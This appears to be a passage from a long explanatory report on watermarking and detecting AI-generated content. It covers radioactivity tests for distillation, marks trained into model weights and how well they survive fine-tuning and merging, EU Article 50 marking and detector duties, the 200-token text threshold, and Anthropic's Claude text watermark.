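The third step was essential. When Alice could only query the model, omitting this step gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had not been trained on watermarked text. Including it raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model.

Bob can weaken the trace, for example by fine-tuning his model again on human-written text. When the researchers did this, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence. Alice's choices have a larger effect. In a separate test, lists that depended on one preceding token gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴, while lists that depended on four gave about 0.04, which is much weaker evidence. The test also lost much of its power when she questioned the model in a different language from the training text. All these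 results concern fine-tuning, in which a model sees a fairly small dataset several times, so they do not show that Alice could detect the trace if her text were among the trillions of tokens in a large model's initial training.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses the effect to find out whether a developer has trained on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, by watermarking the benchmark's questions. *TextSeal* extends the method to distillation, which means training a "student" model on a stronger model's output. It reports that the student inherits a detectable trace even though the watermark does not favour any word on average. The choice of each word still depends on the key, and the student learns some of those choices.

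Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). A radioactivity test could supply evidence in such a dispute, and it works best on open-weight models, which several of these companies publish. But the test requires the model being distilled to have watermarked its text at the time. Anthropic announced a text watermark only in August 2026, for future Claude models, so text from earlier ones would not carry it.

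A positive result would not prove a breach of contract either. Bob may have scraped Alice's text from public websites, or hired people who secretly used her chatbot to write their answers. The EU form requires developers to name any general-purpose model on the market that they distil. An authority could compare a positive test result with the developer's answer, and this comparison is the most direct connection between the data duties and watermarking.

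Radioactivity is of little use for checking a single text because the trace shows up only across many thousands of tokens. In a normal answer from Bob's model, the trace is usually too weak for Alice's detector to identify the answer as AI-generated.

### Do forensic detectors need more generators?

A forensic detector has to recognise output from models its builders have never seen. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on images from a single generator, and it also recognised images from several others of similar design. Diffusion models, which start from random static, then replaced that older design. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) showed that a detector trained by the earlier method classified most diffusion images as real.

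In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2025) tested how the variety of generators in the training data affects detection. They downloaded thousands of text-to-image models, generated pictures with them and added output from dozens of other well-known open and commercial systems, which gave them 2.7 million images from 4,803 models. Detectors improved as the number of models in the training set grew, even when the models had similar designs. Greater variety in design also helped. This is good evidence that detector builders need images from many generators and not just many images, though a detector trained on thousands of old generators could still fail on a new type.

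People building detectors need samples of a model's output, but the EU's training summaries describe only the data used to train it. China's checks on training data, part of its approval process for AI services, do not supply output samples either. To get them from a commercial service, a builder needs an account, enough money to generate thousands of images, and terms of use that permit it. Article 53 does not give accredited researchers free access to new generators or require developers to deposit sample output at release. Either rule would help detection far more than a longer list of scraped domains.

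Park and Owens could collect so many models because the developers had published the weights. Open release makes it easy for users to remove marks, as the beach example showed, but it also lets anyone produce training examples for a detector without asking permission. Owners of closed models can mark everything their models generate, but outsiders who want to build an independent detector depend on the access those owners sell.

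### Proposals that combine licences, opt-outs and labels

Several governments have dealt with training rights and AI labelling in the same document, partly because creative workers ask for both. A photographer may want payment when a developer trains a model on her pictures, and may also want customers to know when a competing picture is AI-generated.

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* consultation, which opened in December 2024, proposed letting developers train on works unless the rights holder had opted out, along with more disclosure about training data. It also supported labelling AI output in principle and asked whether the law should require it, a question that did not depend on the choice about opt-outs. Many creators objected to the opt-out. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to report on the use of copyright works in AI development by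 March 2026, and in that report the government no longer preferred the opt-out.

The European Parliament went further in a resolution of 10 March 2026, adopted by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The resolution does not bind the Commission. Its text, also titled *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls for a working licensing market and an itemised list of the copyrighted works in a model's training data. If a developer failed to meet the transparency duties, courts would presume that it had used the works unless it proved otherwise. In a separate paragraph, members stressed the need for clear labels on purely AI-generated content, so that platforms could detect it and tell their users.

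Parliament also suggested that rights holders watermark their works, that developers be required to leave these marks intact, and that search tools be used to find them in training material. This would help a photographer prove that a developer had used her pictures. It would not identify AI output, and these watermarks would need a different signal from those that label content as AI-generated.

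Opponents dispute the copyright half of such packages. In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) defends the EU's opt-out as a workable compromise and says it spares developers barriers such as a presumption of use. He wants standard machine-readable opt-outs so that both sides know which ones are valid. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that individual licences will never cover most of the content developers use, because deals happen between the largest companies on each side, and proposes a collective payment instead. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported that the Commission is reviewing the rules and held a consultation on copyright, including its use in AI, until 3 November. The app company in the beach example will have the same duty to mark its pictures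 whatever the outcome of this dispute.

A file's metadata can cover both origin and training. A signed C2PA record can hold a statement of origin alongside other information from the publisher, including a notice about AI training. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reads the EU's code of practice on marking as encouraging this kind of richer record. The statement of origin describes how someone made the picture, while the training notice covers whether a crawler may use it to train a model, and neither implies the other. A genuine photograph may carry no opt-out, because the photographer doesn't mind or has never heard of the option. An app could also attach an opt-out to everything its customers generate, whether or not they have any copyright in it. A detector that treated an opt-out as a sign of human work would misclassify both pictures.

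Because both statements share a record, a social network that strips the metadata from a photograph removes both the evidence of where it came from and the notice to crawlers not to train on it. Companies that sign the code on marking commit to keeping existing marks, where technically feasible, on content that users feed into their systems, but this commitment does not cover files that a crawler collects for training.

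## Marks built into the model during training

In the radioactivity experiments, Bob's model picked up traces of Alice's watermark without anyone intending it. A developer can also deliberately train its own model to put a mark in everything it generates. Regulators are interested in such marks because users of open weights can leave out a watermark that is added by separate code. The first open release of Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, had a watermark added by separate code, and *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an example of a mark that was very easy to switch off.

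If the weights themselves produce the mark, copies of the weights produce it too. In the beach example, the fine-tuner and the app company would pass it on without doing anything. Even pictures that someone generated at home with her own software would carry it.

A built-in mark has to survive changes to the content, such as cropping or paraphrasing, and changes to the model, such as further training. Researchers call the first ability robustness and the second durability.

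### Fingerprints in the training images

Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, put the mark into the training data. They worked with generative adversarial networks, the type of image generator that diffusion models later replaced. Their method has four steps:

1. They trained two neural networks together, one to hide a string of 100 bits in a picture and one to read it back. The training penalised wrong bits and changes to the picture's pixels.
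2. They chose one string and hid it in every training picture.
3. They trained the generator on these pictures in the usual way. Nothing in this training refers to the string. The generator reproduces it because it imitates whatever its training pictures have in common.
4. To check a suspect picture, they ran the reading network and counted how many of the 100 bits matched.

In an unmarked picture, each bit has an even chance of matching, so about 50 of the 100 bits match. The researchers set their threshold at 75 matches, which an unmarked picture has roughly a one in 3.5 million chance of reaching.

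The researchers tried five generator designs on faces, bedrooms, cats and other subjects. The reading network recovered at least 98% of the bits in all but one case, where it recovered 93%. In a test on 4,000 real and 4,000 generated pictures, the fingerprint separated the two groups perfectly, while a leading forensic detector of the time scored between 82% and 96%. The effect on quality was small. On a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, the worst change was from 45.2 to 49.0. When the researchers instead trained a generator directly to produce the string, its score rose from 14 to 60. Two older hiding techniques that did not use neural networks failed because the generator did not learn the pattern.

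The fingerprint survived moderate compression and cropping. The researchers rounded the generator's weights and added random noise to them, and the pictures deteriorated badly before the fingerprint became unreadable. They did not test further training on new pictures, which the fine-tuner in the beach example does. The method is also expensive, since each new fingerprint requires a new training run. Fernandez and colleagues put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at about $600,000.

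### A signature in the image decoder

Fernandez and colleagues avoided that cost by changing a finished model. They worked with latent diffusion models, which first compose a picture in a compressed form and then turn it into pixels with a component called the decoder. They changed only the decoder.

They began by training a network to hide messages in pictures and another, the extractor, to read them. During this training they cropped and compressed the marked pictures so that the extractor would learn to read damaged ones. They then discarded the hiding network, chose a fixed signature of 48 bits and adjusted the decoder in 100 short steps. In each step the decoder redrew a few ordinary pictures from their compressed form, and the researchers changed its weights to reduce a combined error:

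total error = signature error + λ × picture error

The signature error is high when the extractor reads the wrong bits, and the picture error is high when the result looks different from what the original decoder would have produced. λ sets the balance between the two, and a larger λ gives more faithful pictures but a weaker mark. The adjustment used fewer than 500 pictures and took one minute on a single graphics processor. After that, the decoder put the signature into every picture it produced.

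To check a picture, the developer runs the extractor and counts matching bits. If it requires 41 of the 48 to match, fewer than one unmarked picture in a million will pass. The researchers calculated their false positive rates from the number of bits, because such rare errors are impractical to count. With a stricter threshold that lets through one unmarked picture in a billion, the test detected 99% of unedited marked pictures, 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of those cropped, brightened and compressed. The marked pictures scored no worse for quality than those from the unmarked model.

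A developer can also give each customer a copy of the model with a different signature. In a test with 100,000 simulated customers, the researchers traced an unedited picture to the right customer 98% of the time, but only 40% of the time after the combined edits. Separate signatures are little help when the model is a public download, since everyone gets the same file.

Fernandez and colleagues found it hard to train the mark out of the decoder without causing visible flaws in the pictures. When they averaged two copies with different signatures, the bits that matched in both signatures survived and the rest became random. They did not test ordinary fine-tuning for a new subject, but people who fine-tune these models usually retrain the part that composes the picture and leave the decoder alone, so the beach model would probably keep its mark.

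Individual pictures are easier to attack than the model, especially for someone who knows the generator well or has the extractor. Someone with the extractor can also forge the signature on a genuine photograph. The developer therefore has reason to keep the extractor private.

### Watermarks in the weights of a language model

An ordinary text watermark adjusts the model's next-token probabilities just before the program picks a token. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that in an open model, the weights must produce the adjusted probabilities from the start.

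The most widely used way to train this in is watermark distillation, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer makes two copies of its model. The "teacher" runs with the usual watermarking code, which favours green-list tokens, and the "student" runs without it. Both read the same text. At each position the developer compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's adjusted ones and changes the student's weights to narrow the gap. The quantity to minimise is the sum over all positions of

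KL(teacher's adjusted probabilities ‖ student's probabilities)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. After training, the student favours green tokens without any extra code, and the ordinary detector can count them. In a simpler version, the developer just fine-tunes the student on text from the teacher, so that it plays the parts of both Alice and Bob.

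Another approach is to train the model and its detector together by reinforcement learning. The detector learns to score the model's text higher than unmarked text, and the model learns to write text that scores high. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

GaussMark, a method from 2025, needs no training. The developer adds a small random number to each weight in part of the model and keeps the list of numbers, ε, secret. These changes make some texts slightly more likely and others slightly less. To test a text *x*, the developer calculates the gradient *g*, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the log-probability of *x*. It then measures how well *g* lines up with the secret numbers:

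Z = (ε · g) / (σ‖g‖)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers. For text unrelated to the marked model, Z follows the standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time. Text from the marked model tends to score higher. However, the detector has to run the model and calculate gradients for every text, which takes far more computing than counting green tokens.

A related method called Unremovable puts its random numbers into an extra component that no prominent open model has. Despite the method's name, users of current models could easily remove this component. Gloaguen and colleagues included the method in their tests only for completeness.

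### How well text watermarks survive ordinary changes

People who download open models often modify them for reasons unrelated to watermarks. Gloaguen and colleagues surveyed the research literature and popular models on Hugging Face and identified four common changes. Users quantize a model (store its weights less precisely to save memory), prune it (set some weights to zero), merge it with another model by combining their weights, or fine-tune it. The researchers tested the existing text watermarks against all four changes. Most survived some of them, with mild compression doing the least harm, but none survived all four.

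*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of the losses than earlier work. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. The detector caught all the model's output when separate code added the watermark. When standard distillation was used to build the watermark into the weights, the detector caught 98.7% of English texts and 95.8% of mathematical ones, so the change reduced detection only slightly at first.

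They then fine-tuned the marked models on mathematics or German, without trying to remove the watermark. Detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in the subject used for fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% in other subjects. A company that builds a specialised chatbot this way could lose most of the mark without knowing it was there.

The main aim of the study was to protect the watermark against merging. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, and merging a marked model with an unmarked one dilutes the mark. The researchers' solution was to simulate the dilution during training. At each step they formed a temporary model:

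merged weights = α × marked weights + (1 − α) × original weights

They drew α at random, measured how well the temporary model reproduced the watermark, and used the result to update only the marked weights. This trained the marked model to produce a signal strong enough to survive being mixed with the original. Before any merging, the marked model was about as easy to detect as a model with a standard distilled watermark, and its text was about as good. After merging with one common method, its detection rate was on average 25 percentage points higher than the standard version's, and up to 51 points higher.

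When the researchers merged a model fine-tuned on mathematics with one fine-tuned on German, the watermark became easier to detect than in either of them. Presumably, averaging weakens the changes from each round of fine-tuning but not the watermark, which both models share. Merging can therefore undo some of the damage that fine-tuning does to the watermark.

*OpenStamp* (2026) proposes another watermark for open models and tests it against further training. The researchers trained marked versions of an older Llama model on about 60 million tokens of web text, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a large model. All four watermarks they compared weakened, but OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect. The researchers also report that after someone fine-tunes a model to follow instructions, the watermark can stay strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions. Chatbot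 users mostly see such answers, so a developer that tests only general text may overestimate how well its watermark works.

These text results are weaker than the image results, even where the percentages look similar. At a false positive rate of 1%, a text detector wrongly flags 10,000 of every million human-written texts, while the strict image test would wrongly flag one genuine picture in a billion.

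A weakened text watermark can still help an investigator who has many texts from the same source. Suppose a detector flags about 20 of 100 answers from a fine-tuned chatbot, but would flag only about one of 100 unmarked texts. This would be good evidence of which model the chatbot was built on, but would not show whether a particular essay came from the chatbot.

### From "will" to "encouraged" in the EU code

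The EU's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) relied heavily on these techniques. Under the draft, companies supplying models to others "will" mark output at the model level. A separate measure covered open-weight models, whose developers "will implement structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training". The purpose was to help downstream providers, who could choose a model that already marked its output instead of building a watermark themselves.

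The draft's glossary acknowledged that the security of such marks in downloadable models is "inherently limited", because the developer has to ship the watermark's key with the model, at least implicitly. Anyone with the weights therefore has everything that produces the mark.

*Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, March 2026) dropped both commitments and only encouraged model suppliers to add marks at the model level. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026) kept this wording and defined "encouraged" as recommended but purely voluntary.

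| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model suppliers mark output at model level | "Will" | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Open-weight developers train marks into the weights | "Will" | No such measure | No such measure |
| Model suppliers provide a detector for their model's output | "Will", before release | Encouraged to share theirs with downstream providers | Encouraged, before release |
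| Stages named for adding a watermark | Training, generation or finished output | Training, generation or finished output | Generation or finished output, as examples |

The last row shows a further change between the second draft and the final code. The final code drops training from the examples and uses "model watermarking" to mean adding the watermark while the system generates content. It also encourages suppliers to make this watermarking easy to integrate into the downstream provider's system. A developer could follow that advice by publishing watermarking software alongside its weights, without building a mark into the weights themselves. The fine-tuner in the beach example could then leave the software out.

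### What the Commission's guidelines add

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved in July, take the same position. According to paragraph 27, Article 50 "does not explicitly apply" to general-purpose models. A company that supplies both a model and a system built on it may use a mark in the model to meet its duty for the system. The Commission encourages other developers of generative models, including open-source models, to add marks as far as this is proportionate and feasible.

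In the same paragraph, the European Commission writes that marking at the model level may, "where appropriate", be part of a broader set of measures to reduce "systemic risk". Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to reduce it, so marking might become more than a recommendation for them. These are roughly the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could do harm on a large scale.

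This falls well short of a requirement, because the guidelines are not binding and a developer could argue that other safeguards reduce the risk enough. But if a developer expected its model's output to cause widespread deception, the AI Office could ask why the developer had not added a mark. This route might cover the model behind a leading chatbot, but probably not a small open-weight image generator like the one in the beach example.

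### Does the evidence support the change?

The chairs, Bontcheva and colleagues, gave a legal reason for the change. In their introduction to the March draft, they wrote that they had made parts of the first draft voluntary where these went beyond the AI Act's obligations. They did not mention durability or cost in their explanation.

The legal reason is sound, because negotiators moved the marking duty from models to systems in December 2023 and the code is meant to help companies comply with the Act as adopted. In the final code, "will" indicates a measure that a signatory has to meet to comply with Article 50. Keeping the word for model suppliers would have presented the dropped duty as a legal requirement. Since companies sign the code voluntarily, the chairs could have asked for more than the law requires, but they would have had to separate those promises from the legal duties.

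The technical evidence also supports some caution, at least for text. If a chatbot company fine-tunes an open model and relies on the mark in its weights, the mark may be present in only a fraction of the company's output. The company would still be responsible for that output, because the Commission lets downstream providers use a model supplier's mark only if the mark meets the requirements of Article 50(2). A mark in the weights may also extend to output the law doesn't cover. The Commission's guidelines exempt source code, for example, but a model trained to favour certain tokens may favour them in code as well.

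These problems do not justify dropping every requirement. When a supplier keeps its weights private, customers cannot remove the mark by retraining the model or merging it with another. The first draft used "will" for these suppliers too, which made marking a requirement. It is now only a recommendation for them, even though the fragility of marks in open weights does not affect them.

The published evidence is more encouraging for open-weight image models than for text models. The decoder signature took a minute to add, did not measurably reduce image quality and survived a deliberate attempt to remove it through further training. The study, from 2023, used one type of model, so it does not show that every current image generator could carry a durable mark. But it suggests that lawmakers, without requiring a permanent mark, could have asked open-weight developers to add the best available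 mark before release, provide a detector, and publish detection rates after standard fine-tuning, merging and quantization. Downstream providers would then know whether they could rely on the mark or needed to add their own.

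## The EU duty to mark output and supply a detector

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires a company that builds on someone else's open-weight model to mark its output and make it detectable as artificial, even though the company cannot rely on a mark in the weights to last. The Act gives few details, but two documents from the summer of 2026 add more. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the duty, and the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* lists measures that a company can adopt to show that it complies. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

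### Which output needs a mark

The duty covers audio, images, video and text. The European Commission treats this list as complete but reads each item broadly, so virtual reality can count as video. Partly artificial content is also covered. If a customer uploads a real photograph of the stony beach and asks the app to replace the stones with sand, the app company must mark the result. This applies even if the customer is a private person. In an example from the guidelines, the provider must mark a deepfake on a family's Christmas card even though the sender has no duty to label it. The duty also covers text and images that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, produce for people, but not the agents' intermediate reasoning or web requests.

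Article 50(2) has exceptions for systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, for "standard editing", and for changes that do not substantially alter the user's input. For the last two, the Commission asks whether the edit affects the content's meaning, style or intent, and it gives examples of edits that qualify and edits that do not.

| Needs no mark | Needs a mark |
|---|---|
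| Correcting grammar and spelling | Summarising a text, or rewriting it with a new style and structure |
| Translating a text | Imitating a specific person's voice |
| Small changes to colour and brightness | Changes to colour or brightness so extreme that they alter the message |
| Removing dust spots, blurring faces | Removing, replacing or adding people or objects |

An app that does both kinds of editing has to mark only the second kind, so its provider must either classify every edit or mark everything. Marking everything is simpler, but it makes a genuine photograph easier to discredit through a trivial AI retouch, the attack that Young and colleagues described.

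The Commission also excludes output that cannot mislead a reader or viewer because no person is meant to interpret it, such as messages between machines and source code, including comments that form an integral part of the code. Short text such as single words and image captions needs no mark either. Technical documents may go unmarked if only a limited, predefined group of professionals within the companies concerned will see them and safeguards keep the documents there. The provider of a video game that generates scenes in real time without recording them can leave out the mark if marking isn't technically feasible and the players know that the scenes are AI-generated.

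### Why a mark alone is not enough

The guidelines treat marking and detectability as separate requirements, and a provider that meets only one breaks the law. If the app company put an excellent watermark in the beach picture but kept the decoder to itself, the watermark would not help a viewer on the social network. The company must therefore give the people who may see the picture a way to check it, with a result they can understand.

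Under Article 50(5), they must receive this information at the latest when they are first exposed to the content. The European Commission takes "first exposure" to mean the moment when somebody wants to verify the content and opens the detector, so a notice beside every picture is not required. On this reading, Article 50(2) helps people who already have doubts, but somebody who never suspects the beach picture learns nothing from its invisible marks unless the travel agency or the social network adds a visible label.

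The marks and detectors must also be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. A solution is effective if ordinary people can get a detection result and understand it. The code sets no measure of effectiveness but suggests testing the detector with a panel of users. A solution is reliable if it is accurate on unaltered content. Signatories must measure how often the detector errs on their own output and on other content, across different lengths and subjects.

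Robustness is the ability to withstand later changes. For pictures, the code lists compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning; for text, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. Signatories must also test against deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto something else. Interoperability means that different companies' marks and detectors work together, so a viewer can check a picture without knowing which company's AI made it.

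None of these requirements has a numerical threshold. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates", but neither the code nor the guidelines set a maximum. Until the AI Office endorses common tests, companies use their own, subject to review by the authorities. Two companies could therefore both report that they comply, even if one's detector wrongly flags one in a hundred genuine photographs and the other's flags one in a million.

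The Commission treats "technically feasible" as an objective standard that does not depend on a provider's money or staff, so a company is not excused for being small. It does allow for cost where an expensive technique would add little. It expects companies to use accepted good practice rather than the latest experimental research, and to improve their marks as that practice changes.

### The measures in the code

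The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires two layers of marking for most content, because no single technique currently meets all four requirements.

| Output | Marks required |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Signed metadata and, unless the text is very short, a watermark |
| Free-form text longer than 200 tokens, such as a chatbot's answer | A watermark |
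| Free-form text shorter than 200 tokens | None |
| Mainly instructive output that cannot leave a closed product, such as a car's navigation system | One layer |

A screenshot without metadata may keep its watermark, and an intact file still has its signed record when the watermark is too faint to read. Free-form text gets one layer because it has nowhere to store metadata, so someone who copies a chatbot's answer into an email copies only the characters.

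Signatories may add fingerprinting or logging but cannot rely on these alone. Forensic detection is optional too, because the drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. A company can use different techniques, or only one, instead of the two layers if it can prove to the authorities that its approach works at least as well.

A signatory must also provide a detector for every kind of mark it uses. It can release software, run an online service, or publish a specification that others can use to build their own detector. The detector must be free, except that companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests if the service is expensive to run. Even then, authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups do not pay.

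The detector's result must state whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can download the result as a signed record with a hash of the content they checked, which would let a newspaper show later what it had tested and when. The company must delete the uploaded content immediately after the check. If it replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise the old marks. If it goes out of business, it must hand the detector to the authorities, because pictures made with its system will still be circulating.

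The code makes an exception to public access for text watermarks. Because their results can be misleading, a signatory may restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, media, researchers and educational organisations. The code calls this restriction temporary but sets no end date. Restricting access keeps weak results away from people who might treat them as proof, and stops attackers from making unlimited attempts to remove the mark. However, a student accused after a university checks their essay might have no way of repeating the test.

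Interoperability has a deadline of 2 February 2027. For metadata there is already an open standard, but a viewer who finds a picture without metadata currently has to guess whose watermark decoder to try. By that date, signatories must adopt at least one of these solutions:

- **A common way to send queries.** A checking tool could pass the beach picture to many companies' detectors and interpret all the answers.
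- **A signpost.** The picture would contain a second mark, which anyone can read, indicating which detector to use.
- **A shared detector.** A group of companies would run one service that recognises all their marks, and other signatories could join.
- **Another solution** that works comparably well.

A signpost mark spares platforms from running every detector on every upload, but if an attacker removes it, the checker may have to guess which detector to use. A shared query method has no extra mark to remove, but it produces far more traffic. The code obliges only signatories to take part, whichever solution a company chooses.

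### Why the threshold is 200 tokens

A text watermark is a statistical pattern, and a short text contains too few words to show it. In a simplified scheme, the secret key puts half of all possible tokens on the green list, instead of the quarter in the radioactivity experiments. Someone writing without the key will choose green tokens half the time by chance, so a human text of 200 tokens has about 100 green ones. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number usually varies, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7.

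If a detector finds 130 green tokens, it calculates how many standard deviations this is above the expected number:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.24

About 11 in a million human texts would score this high. If a text has only 50 tokens and the same 65% share of green tokens, it contains 32.5 green tokens on average, compared with 25 expected by chance, and z falls to 7.5 / √12.5 = 2.12. About 17,000 in a million human texts would reach that score. A 65% share in a text of *n* tokens gives z = 0.3√*n*, so a text must be four times as long to double the score.

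| Tokens | z at 65% green | Human texts scoring as high, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.12 | 17,000 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 1,350 |
| 200 | 4.24 | 11 |
| 400 | 6.00 | 0.001 |

If a university checked 100,000 essays that students had written themselves, a threshold of 4.24 would lead to about one false accusation and a threshold of 2.12 to about 1,700.

Editing weakens the evidence too. If a user replaces half of a 200-token answer with her own words, the text will contain about 115 green tokens, and z is again 2.12. Replacing half the text therefore lowers z as much as cutting it to a quarter of its length.

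Real schemes differ in how many tokens they favour and how strongly, and some have no green list, so these figures do not describe any company's detector. The code's only justification for the threshold is that current techniques reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at 200 tokens, but it does not define that level. The code says the threshold is expected to fall as techniques improve. According to Uuk's summary of a Euractiv report, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the drafters had discussed the figure with major providers. Two hundred tokens is about 150 English words, so many social media posts and product reviews fall below the threshold.

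### Relying on a supplier's mark

Both the guidelines and the code let a provider such as the app company use marks and detectors from the model's developer or a specialist firm, along with the supplier's test results and documentation. But the authority will hold the app company responsible if the supplier's watermark is missing or unreadable.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that Claude's text watermark applies at the level of the model, so a company that builds a writing assistant on Claude receives watermarked text automatically. For six older models, however, the watermark may be unreliable if the company changes certain settings, such as "temperature", which controls how readily the model chooses less likely words. A company that raised the temperature to get livelier advertising copy could lose the watermark it was relying on.

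File formats can cause a similar gap. Anthropic attaches signed metadata when Claude itself creates a supported file. But if the writing assistant uses its own software to turn Claude's text into a PDF, it has to add the metadata itself. Anthropic advises companies that build on Claude to make their own assessment of their duties under Article 50.

The app company in the beach example is worse off, because the fine-tuned open-weight model may have come without a working mark. The company can use the open C2PA standard for metadata and run its finished pictures through another supplier's watermark encoder. It also needs a matching decoder that the public can use.

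### Dates, fines and supervision

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the EU market on or after that day. The Digital Omnibus on AI gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. This extension covers only marking and detection under Article 50(2), so providers of existing chatbots still had to ensure from August that users were told they were talking to an AI. Providers do not have to mark content that their systems generated before 2 August.

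A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. If the app company's turnover is €2 million, its maximum fine is €60,000. A separate ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, also took effect on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines for breaking that ban can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

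The duty can apply to companies outside the EU if their systems' output is used in the EU. The guidelines make an allowance for foreign providers that do not offer their systems in the EU and whose output reaches the EU by a route they could not foresee. Even then, an authority may treat the output itself as non-compliant. Anyone can complain to an authority about a suspected breach, and authorities can investigate on their own initiative.

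### Who signed the code

The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have assessed the code as adequate, so authorities will focus on whether a signatory has carried out the code's measures, and may reduce a fine because of its commitments. But signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

Companies that do not sign the code have the same duty to mark their output but must show that their own methods are good enough. The guidelines recommend that they compare their methods with the code point by point, and state that they should expect more requests for information. According to the European Commission's page on the code, different national authorities will assess such methods individually, so a method accepted in one country could be rejected in another.

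The law firm MLGTS (2026) reported that companies had to apply by 22 July to appear on the first list of signatories. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of that month. By 18 November, 266 had signed, and 103 of these had signed the section on marking and detection, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Others are much smaller or have little to do with building AI, such as the Barcelona Provincial Council.

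Several well-known companies are missing from that section's list, including Adobe, Amazon, Apple, DeepSeek, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI. They may still mark their output and comply with the Act in other ways, but they have not promised to offer free detectors on the code's terms or to meet the February deadline for interoperability. A shared detector that covered only signatories would miss a good deal of realistic synthetic content, since Midjourney and Stability AI are known for image generation and ElevenLabs for synthetic voices.

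### Anthropic's text watermark

Companies had been marking AI-generated images for years before the law required it, but they were slower to mark text. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed a text watermark while working at OpenAI in 2022, and a colleague implemented and tested it. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leadership decided against using it, mainly because they feared customers would switch to a competitor without a watermark. Google later used a similar method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot but tightly restricted access to the detector. A legal duty reduces the risk of losing customers this way, because competitors in the same market must also mark their text.

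SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed its plan in a help article on 10 August 2026. The article did not explain the method, and readers speculated about hidden characters. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published four days later, identified the method as a version of SynthID-Text. The watermark adds no characters to the text and contains no information about the user. The announcement was about future models, but Anthropic also said it was working to add the watermark to older ones. Its list of supported models now has 19 entries, including older models such as Claude Opus 3.

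Anthropic says it applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. The AI researcher Raschka questioned this, arguing that Anthropic could in principle switch the watermark on for European users only, since it is added while the model generates text and needs no retraining. One reply was that a provider cannot know where a text will end up. For example, a consultant in New York may use Claude to write a report for a client in Paris. The Commission's allowance for unforeseeable use would not clearly protect Anthropic here, because it is meant for systems that providers do not offer in the EU.

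Anthropic also marks more than the law requires. The guidelines exempt translations, but Claude's translations carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word. If a novelist translates her own book with Claude, a detector may find a mark in a text whose story and ideas are entirely hers. Comments in computer code may also carry a watermark, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that even proofreading can leave a detectable one. Anthropic warns that a positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

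### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

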